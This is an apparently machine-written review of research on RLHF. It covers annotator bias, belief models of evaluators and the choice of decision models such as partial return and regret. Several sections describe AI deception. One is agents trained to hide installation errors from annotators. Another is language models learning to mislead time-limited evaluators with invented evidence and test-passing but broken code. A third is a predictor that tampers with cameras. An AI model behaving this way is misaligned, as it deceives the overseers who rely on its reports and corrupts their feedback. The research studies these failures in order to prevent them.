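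Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that AI researchers should learn from this work, since few AI researchers have any training in data collection. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, go further and describe RLHF as a kind of survey, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine their answers. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, often leaving unclear what a question measures and which population the annotators are supposed to represent. They also describe RLHF as a form of content moderation, because developers tell annotators in advance what counts as good behaviour, and the annotators' answers determine what a system may say.

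Eckman (2025) recommends writing instructions that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, testing them before use, recruiting many kinds of annotators and paying them adequately. Developers can also test the layout of the task. *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning* (Eckman, Kern and colleagues) describes an experiment in which about 900 people labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five versions of the task. Each tweet received three labels in every version, so the researchers could compare the labels and the models trained on them across versions.

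If the panel doesn't match the population, the developer can reweight the labels. Suppose 80% of a panel are under 40, and 25% of them find a chatbot's reply offensive, compared with 50% of the older members. The panel's figure is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%. If the population is split evenly between the two age groups, the adjusted figure is 37.5%. This adjustment is right only if the older panel members resemble other people their age, but people over 40 who do online annotation work may be unusual in other ways.

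### Weighting labels by confidence

Annotators often have some idea of when they are guessing. Suppose one annotator is 90% sure that A is better, and two others are each 60% sure that B is. A majority vote picks B. But if the three err independently and their confidence is accurate, the first annotator's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, and each of the other two answers divides those odds by 1.5. The result is 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that A is better.

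AISI lists whether to weight answers by annotators' confidence as an open question for alignment, along with whether annotators should discuss their answers first or spend longer on them. Spending longer on each label means collecting fewer labels, so it has to improve accuracy enough to compensate. Weighting by confidence makes the results less accurate when people are confidently wrong, as many are on the Linda problem. A developer can check for this with questions that have known answers, and give less weight to annotators whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

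### Letting a language model judge which labels are biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to identify suspect comparisons. The model estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The researchers then give each comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

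where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. When the reward model starts out indifferent between two answers, the first comparison moves it 20 times as far as the second. One sound label can then outweigh three biased ones.

D depends on both the question and the answer the annotator chose. Someone who gets the Linda problem right therefore keeps a high β. That label is especially valuable because most people get the problem wrong, and a method that discounted every label on a tricky question would lose it.

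Horter and colleagues used two sets of test questions about cognitive biases, one of 205 and one of about 29,000. For each question, they paired the correct answer with the one a biased person would give, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model. On the larger set, the language model trained with the new method answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training and 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1. When the biased answer was marked as preferred five times out of six, the model answered correctly 53.5% of the time with the new method and 1.8% with the fixed β.

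The method scored 49.2% on the smaller set, compared with about 10% when β was fixed. It beat the untrained model by 8 points, but with only 21 test questions, the difference was not statistically significant. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, barely changed.

The biased labels were simulated, and each question had a correct answer and one clearly biased alternative. The results therefore show that the method works when biases are of known types and easy to separate from sound judgement. A real comparison between two chatbot replies may involve several biases at once, or a difference in taste that looks like a bias.

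The detector has biases too. For the larger set, Horter and colleagues used a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which systematically labelled the unbiased answer as the biased one on some types of question. They corrected this by reversing its outputs for those types, using 20 labelled examples per type. They also used labelled data to choose k and θ. After the correction, the detector identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. On the question types where it was more than 85% accurate, training with the method improved the results by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. The improvement was at most one point on the four types where the detector did little better than guessing.

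The method therefore requires the developer to already know, for some questions, which answer is biased. This is reasonable for probability puzzles, but nobody knows the correct answer in the example of the woman's doughnuts, so a detector can't be calibrated against it, which is Christiano's problem again. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-established experiments show that people are less rational.

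### Minority views

Filtering by agreement with other annotators is the filtering method most likely to remove minority views. If a developer had dropped the psychiatrist who disagreed most with the other two about boundaries, the data would have excluded the only one who insisted on an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI. Agreement would have gone up, and the developer might have mistaken this for an improvement in quality.

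Consistency tests are safer because they compare people with themselves, so someone with an unusual but stable opinion passes. In PluriHarms, demographic and political characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, which is some evidence that filtering did not remove particular groups, although small effects remain possible. But the annotators it removed were on average more permissive about harm. Some may have had no settled view, and others may have seen a difference between requests that the researchers considered equivalent. One annotator scored such a pair 93 and 12, the first for a security researcher asking how to reverse-engineer an app and the second for a student asking the same.

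Repeating identical items avoids that dispute, and asking annotators to explain a contradiction can show whether they made a mistake or had a reason for it. Developers can also train one reward model with the suspect labels and another without them, then look at the cases where the two disagree before deciding whose answers to discard.

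## Interpreting feedback from people who misjudge what they see

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched the hand on video and sometimes gave positive feedback when it was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp on screen.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to show why a system needs a belief model, which represents what an annotator thinks happened given what they saw. A system that ignores the annotator's beliefs learns from the positive label that holding a hand in front of a ball is good. If it accounts for the annotator's belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it can credit the label to grasping instead. The problem can arise whenever annotators can't see part of a system's work, as when users rate a chatbot's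 answer without seeing the web pages it drew on. It affects even annotators without the biases described in the previous section.

### Training on appearances

Standard RLHF assumes that annotators see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a belief matrix, B. Each row stands for an observation o that the annotator might make, and each column for a course of events s that might have happened. The entry B(s | o) is the probability the annotator gives to s after seeing o.

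The main example is an AI agent that installs software while the annotator sees only the log. If the installation fails, the agent can leave the error message visible or add a few characters to its command to hide it. Suppose a success is worth 4 to the annotator, a visible error 0, and a hidden error −1 because it is harder to fix. Successes and hidden errors both leave no message in the log, and the annotator thinks the two are equally likely.

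| What the annotator sees | Belief in success (worth 4) | Belief in a visible error (worth 0) | Belief in a hidden error (worth −1) | How much it looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent log | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Error message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the return as it looks to the annotator:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

Here o(s) is what the annotator sees when s happens, G(s′) is the true return of s′, and the sum runs over everything that might have happened. For the silent log this gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. With β = 1, the annotator prefers the silent log to the error message 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) = 82% of the time. This choice is reasonable given what the annotator knows, but it rewards the agent for hiding the failure whenever the installation has failed. Hiding an error looks better than showing it if annotators think that more than one silent log in five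 means success.

Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs, the return an agent appears to earn, instead of G, the return it actually earns, apart from an added constant. Suppose the installation works one time in five. An agent that leaves errors visible earns 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, but appears to earn 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. An agent that hides errors earns 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 on average, but appears to earn 1.5 because its log never shows an error. Training therefore favours the agent that hides errors.

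Their theorem about what goes wrong follows from some simple bookkeeping. A run that looks better than it is has an overestimation error, and a run that looks worse than it is has an underestimation error. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors under a policy π, then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

where J is the policy's true average return and J_obs is the average return as it looks to the annotator. Suppose the policy that looks best is not the policy that is best. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so it must have a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better by increasing overestimation, as the agent that hides errors does. They call it overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation at the expense of real value. The proof requires that what happened fully determines what the annotator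 sees. The same problems affect direct preference optimisation.

An agent overjustifies when it makes the outcome worse in order to show that it did good work. Suppose the log reports only errors, and annotators suspect that a silent log may mean the agent skipped the installation. A successful installation with a silent log is worth 4, one with a long log that nobody wants to read is worth 3, and a skipped installation is worth 0. If annotators think that half of all silent logs mean success, a silent log looks worth 2, so the agent learns to print the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

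Neither problem would arise if annotators knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. For example, they would know that if an agent never hides errors, a silent log means success. Lang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect this of annotators, and it is especially hard during training, when the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

### Correcting for what the annotator believed

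Suppose the developer knows the belief matrix. From the 82% preference, the system can work out that the silent log looked worth 1.5 more than the error message. If a visible error counts as 0, then

0.5 G(success) + 0.5 G(hidden error) = 1.5

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, 4 and −1, satisfy it, but so do 3 and 0, or −1 and 4. If the last pair were correct, the agent should make the installation fail and then hide the error.

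A different kind of observation can provide a second equation. Suppose some logs also report a test of the installed software, and annotators who see a passed test are 90% sure of success. These logs look worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5, so

0.9 G(success) + 0.1 G(hidden error) = 3.5

Only 4 and −1 satisfy both equations. Another observation that left annotators 50% sure would have added nothing.

In general, ambiguity remains if the return function could change without changing how any observation looks. Lang and colleagues count only changes that some reward function could produce. This narrows the possibilities because a return is a sum of rewards for separate steps, so labels on one run can reveal the value of a step that also occurs in another. The restriction removes all the ambiguity in their version of the long-log example, but not in their version of the hidden-error example, where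 the remaining possibilities include reward functions that make it arbitrarily valuable to suppress error messages.

The developer also has to know the annotators' beliefs accurately. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of the errors in the returns depends on how much the annotator's beliefs vary between observations. If the developer thinks annotators are 80% sure after a passed test when they are 90% sure, the two equations give about 4.8 for a success and −1.8 for a hidden error, which is still the right order. If a passed test makes annotators only 55% sure and the developer assumes 52%, the equations give 7.75 and −4.75.

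Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four simulated cases, using an annotator whose beliefs and choice probabilities they knew exactly. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also constructed an example in which some of the return functions that fit the corrected feedback lead to worse behaviour than no correction. A developer might get better results by paying a few annotators to inspect the computer after each installation and combining their judgements with cheaper ones based on the log.

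### Features and blind spots

Real logs can run to thousands of lines, and nobody who reads one assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code has a security flaw. A run ξ has true feature strengths λ(ξ), and an annotator who observes o believes the strengths are ε(o). If R gives the value the person places on each feature, the true return and the annotator's score are

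G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ and G_O(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ

Because R is the same in both formulas, a system can infer it from the annotator's scores and then use it to calculate true returns. The formulas also cover annotators who see everything but don't understand it, such as a reviewer who reads a piece of code but misses a flaw in it.

In one example, a reviewer cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. The reviewer scores four pieces of code, only one of which has a security flaw, and doesn't notice the flaw. It is then impossible to learn from the scores how the reviewer values security flaws, and a return function that rewards them fits the scores just as well as the true one.

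Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw the reviewer notices, solves the problem. Suppose the reviewer gives 3 to the code with the unnoticed flaw and −2 to otherwise identical code whose flaw they noticed. Given information about which flaws the reviewer noticed, a system can infer that a flaw lowers the score by 5 and correct the 3 to −2. The reviewer can therefore miss some flaws, as long as they notice others and the system has information about which ones.

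Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the return function. This is true if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features the annotator believed were present in the observations. This condition requires the annotator to notice, at least sometimes, each kind of problem that can occur.

A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features an annotator uses. Lang and Forré prove that a complete model is enough if it covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true returns and annotator's scores that the true model allows. A covering model may use entirely different features, but its extra flexibility can create ambiguity.

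One example is a robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The annotator views the grid from the side and can't tell an arrangement from its mirror image. A model with a separate reward for every arrangement covers the annotator's model, but the reward for pressing could be 1 higher in one arrangement and 1 lower in its mirror image without changing any score. If the developer knows that the annotator doesn't care about orientation, and requires the same reward for mirrored and rotated arrangements, the ambiguity disappears.

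For more realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose building the covering model from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Other researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to directions in the internal activity of such networks. One copy of the network would read the full run, and its activity would stand in for the true features. A second copy would imitate the annotator's understanding of what they saw. Developers would use the second copy to fit reward weights to the annotator's scores, then apply the same weights to the first.

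The hard part is giving the imitating copy the annotator's blind spots. If the annotator merely lacks information, developers can show the network only what the annotator saw. Training then works like ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model sees no more than the annotator did. If the annotator also understands less than the network, Lang and Forré suggest telling the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. But an instruction may change what a network writes without changing its internal activity, and an early version may not make the same mistakes as people. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, which they did not test.

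### Beliefs about what an agent can do

Annotators also have beliefs about what an agent will do next. Suppose they compare two short clips of a self-driving car, one taking a fast road along a cliff and the other taking a longer road inland. The cliff road is better only if the car can drive it safely after training.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, include these beliefs in the Boltzmann-rational formula. In their version, the annotator values an action by its advantage:

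A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then behaves as the annotator expects, and V is the expected return if it behaves as the annotator expects from the start.

In the simplest example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a further choice that either gains or loses 10. An annotator who expects the agent to choose correctly 90% of the time thinks the risky action is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the trained agent chooses correctly only 30% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, and the annotator has taught the agent to prefer it to the safe one. An annotator who instead underestimates a capable agent makes it too cautious.

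Dandekar and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with cliffs, using four agents that made random moves at different rates. Simulated annotators assumed various rates when they compared routes. For three of the four agents, returns were highest when the annotators assumed the correct rate. When the rate was 50%, for example, the average return was −7.4 if annotators knew this and −8.5 if they assumed no random moves. The agent with a 10% rate did better when annotators assumed it made no random moves.

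They also recruited 259 people for a study with a driving simulator. Before comparing clips, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither video. They then judged 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

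The study is reasonable evidence that what people see of an agent affects their labels, though the crash may have made participants think more about road safety in general, not just about this car's abilities. The analysis also used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about an agent's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. Showing them its behaviour could also help with silent logs, because annotators would know better how often the agent hides errors.

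### Evaluators with too little time

People who have all the information they need to judge an answer can still misjudge it if they don't have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to such people. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a language model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

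For answers to reading questions, the reward came from either a general reward model trained on comparisons from a public chatbot site or a specialised one trained on judgements of similar answers. Programs were rewarded for passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code. RLHF barely changed how often the language models were right but considerably changed the evaluators' verdicts.

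| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wrong answers became harder to catch after RLHF. The evaluators had not become careless, since they still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before. On reading questions, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. On programming tasks, they wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.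 The equivalent program from before RLHF failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model received a passage cut so short that in 86–88% of cases it lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could therefore learn to be persuasive but not to answer correctly. When they ran the original code themselves, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

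Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages, and this time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model did not become more accurate, but it does not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

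The original researchers defended their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They said many companies have to shorten texts during training, and real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. Real evaluators do have limited time, but the human participants in this study could at least consult the passage. A reward model that isn't given the passage has less information than they had.

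The human results still show that RLHF can produce wrong answers that people find more convincing, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does so when the system and the reward model have the information they need. In the corrected run, giving right answers was apparently an easier way to earn reward than making wrong ones sound good. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that misleading behaviour has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

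### Predicting the annotator instead of the truth

Annotators could give better feedback if they could ask the system what they had missed. For example, an agent that suppressed the error message from a failed installation may well have information about the failure that the annotator lacks. But developers would first have to train the system to answer honestly, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard.

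"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical system that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. In one version, the cameras monitor a diamond. Developers train another component, the reporter, on answers from people who watch the footage. The reporter is meant to use the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is safe.

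The developers want a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would say.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Annotator's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
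| A thief takes it and makes the camera show it in place | Gone | Safe | Safe |

If the training data contain only the cases in the first two rows, the translator and the human simulator both fit perfectly. If the data also contain cases like the third row, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the annotator's mistakes. Removing every mistaken label would therefore only make the two reporters fit equally well. More labels of the same kind don't help either, since the reporters differ only where people can't tell what happened.

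Lang and Forré's proposal also simulates the annotator, but deliberately and in a separate copy of the network. That copy is used to interpret labels, while the other represents what happened. Using two copies would avoid the confusion only if they differed in the same way that the annotator's beliefs differ from the truth.

Developers might instead choose the reporter by some criterion other than its fit to the labels. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation, ran a competition for such ideas. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, as the answers of a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge should. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could exploit this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers, picking one of the possible situations that fit the footage,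 and answering as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary without revealing what the predictor knows. Choosing the simplest or fastest reporter doesn't reliably help, because simulating a person may be simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge.

The problem remains unsolved in general. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that researchers have no surefire way to recover what a model knows, and that the most common approach is to ask it in one way or another. Progress is easier to measure when researchers know what the hidden knowledge is. MATS, a research programme in AI alignment, lists experiments on getting language models to reveal secret knowledge. The most effective methods involved writing the opening words of a model's answer and letting it continue. Examining the model's internal activity also helped, but less.

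Wen and colleagues trained a small network to detect wrong programs from the internal activity of the model that wrote them, which had been trained with RLHF. It did little better than guessing, although the method it was based on had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. This may be partly because the RLHF model lacked information about which of its programs were wrong, so there was nothing for the network to detect.

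ARC now hopes to explain how networks produce their outputs, step by step, and use those explanations to detect misalignment. ARC's executive director calls this "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

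## Choosing a model of how people decide

Even with the right model of an annotator's beliefs, a developer needs a model of how the annotator makes decisions to infer what they want. Standard RLHF still relies on the Boltzmann-rational model, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The example of the woman's lunches shows how much the inferred preferences can depend on which decision model the developer chooses.

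### The doughnut example in numbers

Suppose the woman buys a doughnut 80% of the time when she decides at the shop door, but chooses it only 10% of the time when she decides three steps before the shop. An observer sees equal numbers of both kinds of choice.

If the observer fits a single Boltzmann-rational reward function with β = 1, the fit depends only on the overall share of doughnut choices, which is 45%. The doughnut's estimated reward is then log(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.2 relative to the café, so she seems almost indifferent. This model predicts 45% in both places and is wrong by 35 percentage points in each.

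Now suppose the observer allows for temptation by dividing each value u by 1 + k × delay, with k = 1. The café is one step beyond the doughnut shop. At the door the delays are therefore 0 for the doughnut and 1 for the café, and in advance they are 3 and 4. The two shares give two equations:

u(doughnut) − u(café)/2 = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

u(doughnut)/4 − u(café)/5 = log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20

The solution is about 34 for the café and 18 for the doughnut. The observer now concludes from the same choices that she strongly prefers the café.

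But k = 1 was an assumption. With two equations and two unknown values, other values of k fit her choices just as perfectly.

| Assumed k | Café | Doughnut | Predicted share of doughnuts if she decides one step before the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 29 | 20% |
| 1 | 34 | 18 | 11% |
| 2 | 38 | 14 | 5% |

The café is ahead for every k above zero, but its lead varies widely. The last column shows how the observer could narrow down k by recording choices at a third distance.

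The form of the discounting is also an assumption. Many models use exponential discounting, which multiplies a value by the same factor for every step of delay. It can't explain her choices, because moving both meals three steps further away shrinks the difference between their discounted values without changing which is larger. Her behaviour alone also can't rule out that she really wants different things in the two places.

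### Partial return and regret

Developers face a similar choice when annotators compare parts of a longer task, such as two short clips of a robot. They have to assume what makes people prefer one clip to another. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip. This sum, Σr, is called the partial return, and the model is

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂)

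Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were. They measure this by the clip's regret, which is how much its decisions reduced the best return still available:

regret = V\*(start) − (Σr + V\*(end))

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

V\* is the return someone would get by acting optimally from a given situation onwards. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and two clips each show it taking two steps, starting five steps from the goal. In the first clip it drives towards the goal, and in the second it drives away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the first formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second,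 so the second formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences between the same two clips. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other starts when a crash is imminent and shows the car escaping with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100.

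| Clip | V\* at the start | Partial return | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the car that is about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. The regret model predicts that people will almost always prefer the escape.

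When outcomes depend on luck, Knox and colleagues calculate the regret of each step as V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where Q\* is the expected return of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Dandekar and colleagues' formula in the previous section has the same structure, but uses the later behaviour the annotator expects from the agent instead of optimal behaviour.

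Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons reveal which policies are optimal. Clips in which every decision is optimal have zero regret, and all other clips have more. The clips that never lose to another are therefore exactly the optimal ones, and together they show the best actions in every situation.

Partial return offers no such guarantee. It fails with annotators who never make mistakes, because their answers show too little about how strongly they prefer one clip to another. It also fails when a task can end early. If the vehicle gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, the partial returns of any two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount, and the formula would predict the same answers. But a system trained on that reward function would drive around forever and never reach the goal. Finally, one-step clips contain no information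 about how much a person discounts later rewards.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and road surfaces, roadblocks and coins changed the total by a dollar or two. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons between clips from 50 participants. Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, but both models left much unexplained, since guessing gave a loss of 0.69. Part of the remaining loss was unavoidable because participants could answer that two clips were equally good.

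Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with fewer. The partial return model had an advantage in this test because the researchers had collected extra comparisons chosen to help it. Before that, it had done worse than random driving.

Regret takes more computation, because V\* depends on the reward function that the system is still trying to learn. Each time training adjusts the rewards, the system has to work out optimal behaviour again. Knox and colleagues approximate optimal behaviour by taking the best of a fixed set of policies prepared in advance. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely where they lack expertise.

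The distinction matters little in most language model training, since annotators usually judge a whole answer as a single step. It matters for robots, and would matter for language models if annotators compared segments of long conversations or tasks.

### Getting people to follow the model

A developer can also keep a convenient model and try to make people's answers fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the same kind of delivery task. They wanted to change how people turn their preferences into answers without changing the preferences themselves.

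In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it, but weren't told to use the number. Calculating either number requires the true reward function, which is normally unknown, so this experiment could only show whether people can be influenced at all. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. In the third, only the question changed. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other participants answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to steer them towards partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to steer them towards regret.

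In another version of the training experiment, participants learned the calculation with the delivery van and then compared clips of a spaceship that earned points by different rules.

| Intervention | Intended model | Did answers move towards it? | Reward function learned from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Displaying the number | Regret | Yes | Better |
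| Teaching the calculation | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
| Teaching the calculation | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teaching it, then changing the task | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Teaching it, then changing the task | Regret | No | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | Slightly | Better |
| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues plausibly attribute the worse result for partial return to the identifiability problems described above. If comparisons that follow a model perfectly still don't determine the reward function, teaching people to follow the model more closely doesn't help.

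Only the regret training failed to carry over when the task changed. Regret is hard to calculate, and participants trained to use it reported more difficulty concentrating and following the model than those trained on partial return. They also had less room to improve, because even untrained people's answers fitted regret better than the partial return group's answers fitted partial return after training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

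Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In another experiment, the map had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked some participants "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider both what the vehicle earned on the way and where it ended up. The answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended model.

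Most of these results come from groups of nine or ten people, though the first experiment had about 40 per group. The statistical tests treated each answer, instead of each person, as a separate data point. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared curves by eye to judge whether the learned reward functions had improved. That may be why regret training seemed to help in the new task even though people's answers had not moved towards regret.

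The researchers also told everyone what earned points, so the experiments can't show whether such training would leave people's own preferences unchanged. Only developers who collect answers on purpose can use this approach, because they have to train people before recording their choices. If a company has only a log of the woman's lunches, she has already made those choices without being trained to resist doughnuts.

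Collecting judgments of both outcomes and decisions might be better than choosing one model. For example, people can reveal by judging outcomes that winning the lottery is better than losing, and by judging decisions that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### What a wrong model costs

Real people's reward functions are unknown, so researchers usually measure the cost of a wrong model by simulating people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the standard calculation of how much a situation is worth to someone who acts optimally:

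V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a)(r + γV(s′))

The maximum is over the actions a, the sum is over the situations s′ that might follow, and γ shrinks later rewards. Changing each part of the formula produces a different bias. Lowering γ makes a person short-sighted, exaggerating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic, and replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann-rational choice makes them erratic. Chan and colleagues simulated eight biases at various strengths and inferred each simulated person's rewards from their behaviour.

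When the observer used the correct model, seven of the eight biases could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. In the doughnut example, if the woman never discounted and always chose the café, the observer would learn only that she values it more than the doughnut. If she instead discounts with k = 1 but otherwise makes no mistakes, the observer can learn more. Choosing the doughnut at the door means that the café is worth less than two doughnuts to her, and choosing the café in advance means that it is worth more than 1.25 doughnuts.

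Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulated driving. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Given four possible reward functions, the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 50% for the three-step drivers and 25% for the seven-step drivers, which is no better than guessing.

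But an observer who treats a biased person as Boltzmann-rational can do worse than an observer who ignores the data and keeps their initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because a farther one is beyond their planning horizon. The observer assumes the person considered both rewards and concludes that the far one can't be worth much more than the near one.

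An approximately correct model avoided much of this damage. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modelling a short-sighted person as short-sighted helped even when the model used the wrong kind of short-sightedness. An approximate model may also help in the doughnut example, where the type of discounting matters more to the ranking than the exact k. However, all the people were simulated, and in the experiment with randomly generated tasks the observer chose from only 64 possible reward functions.

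### Small errors in the model

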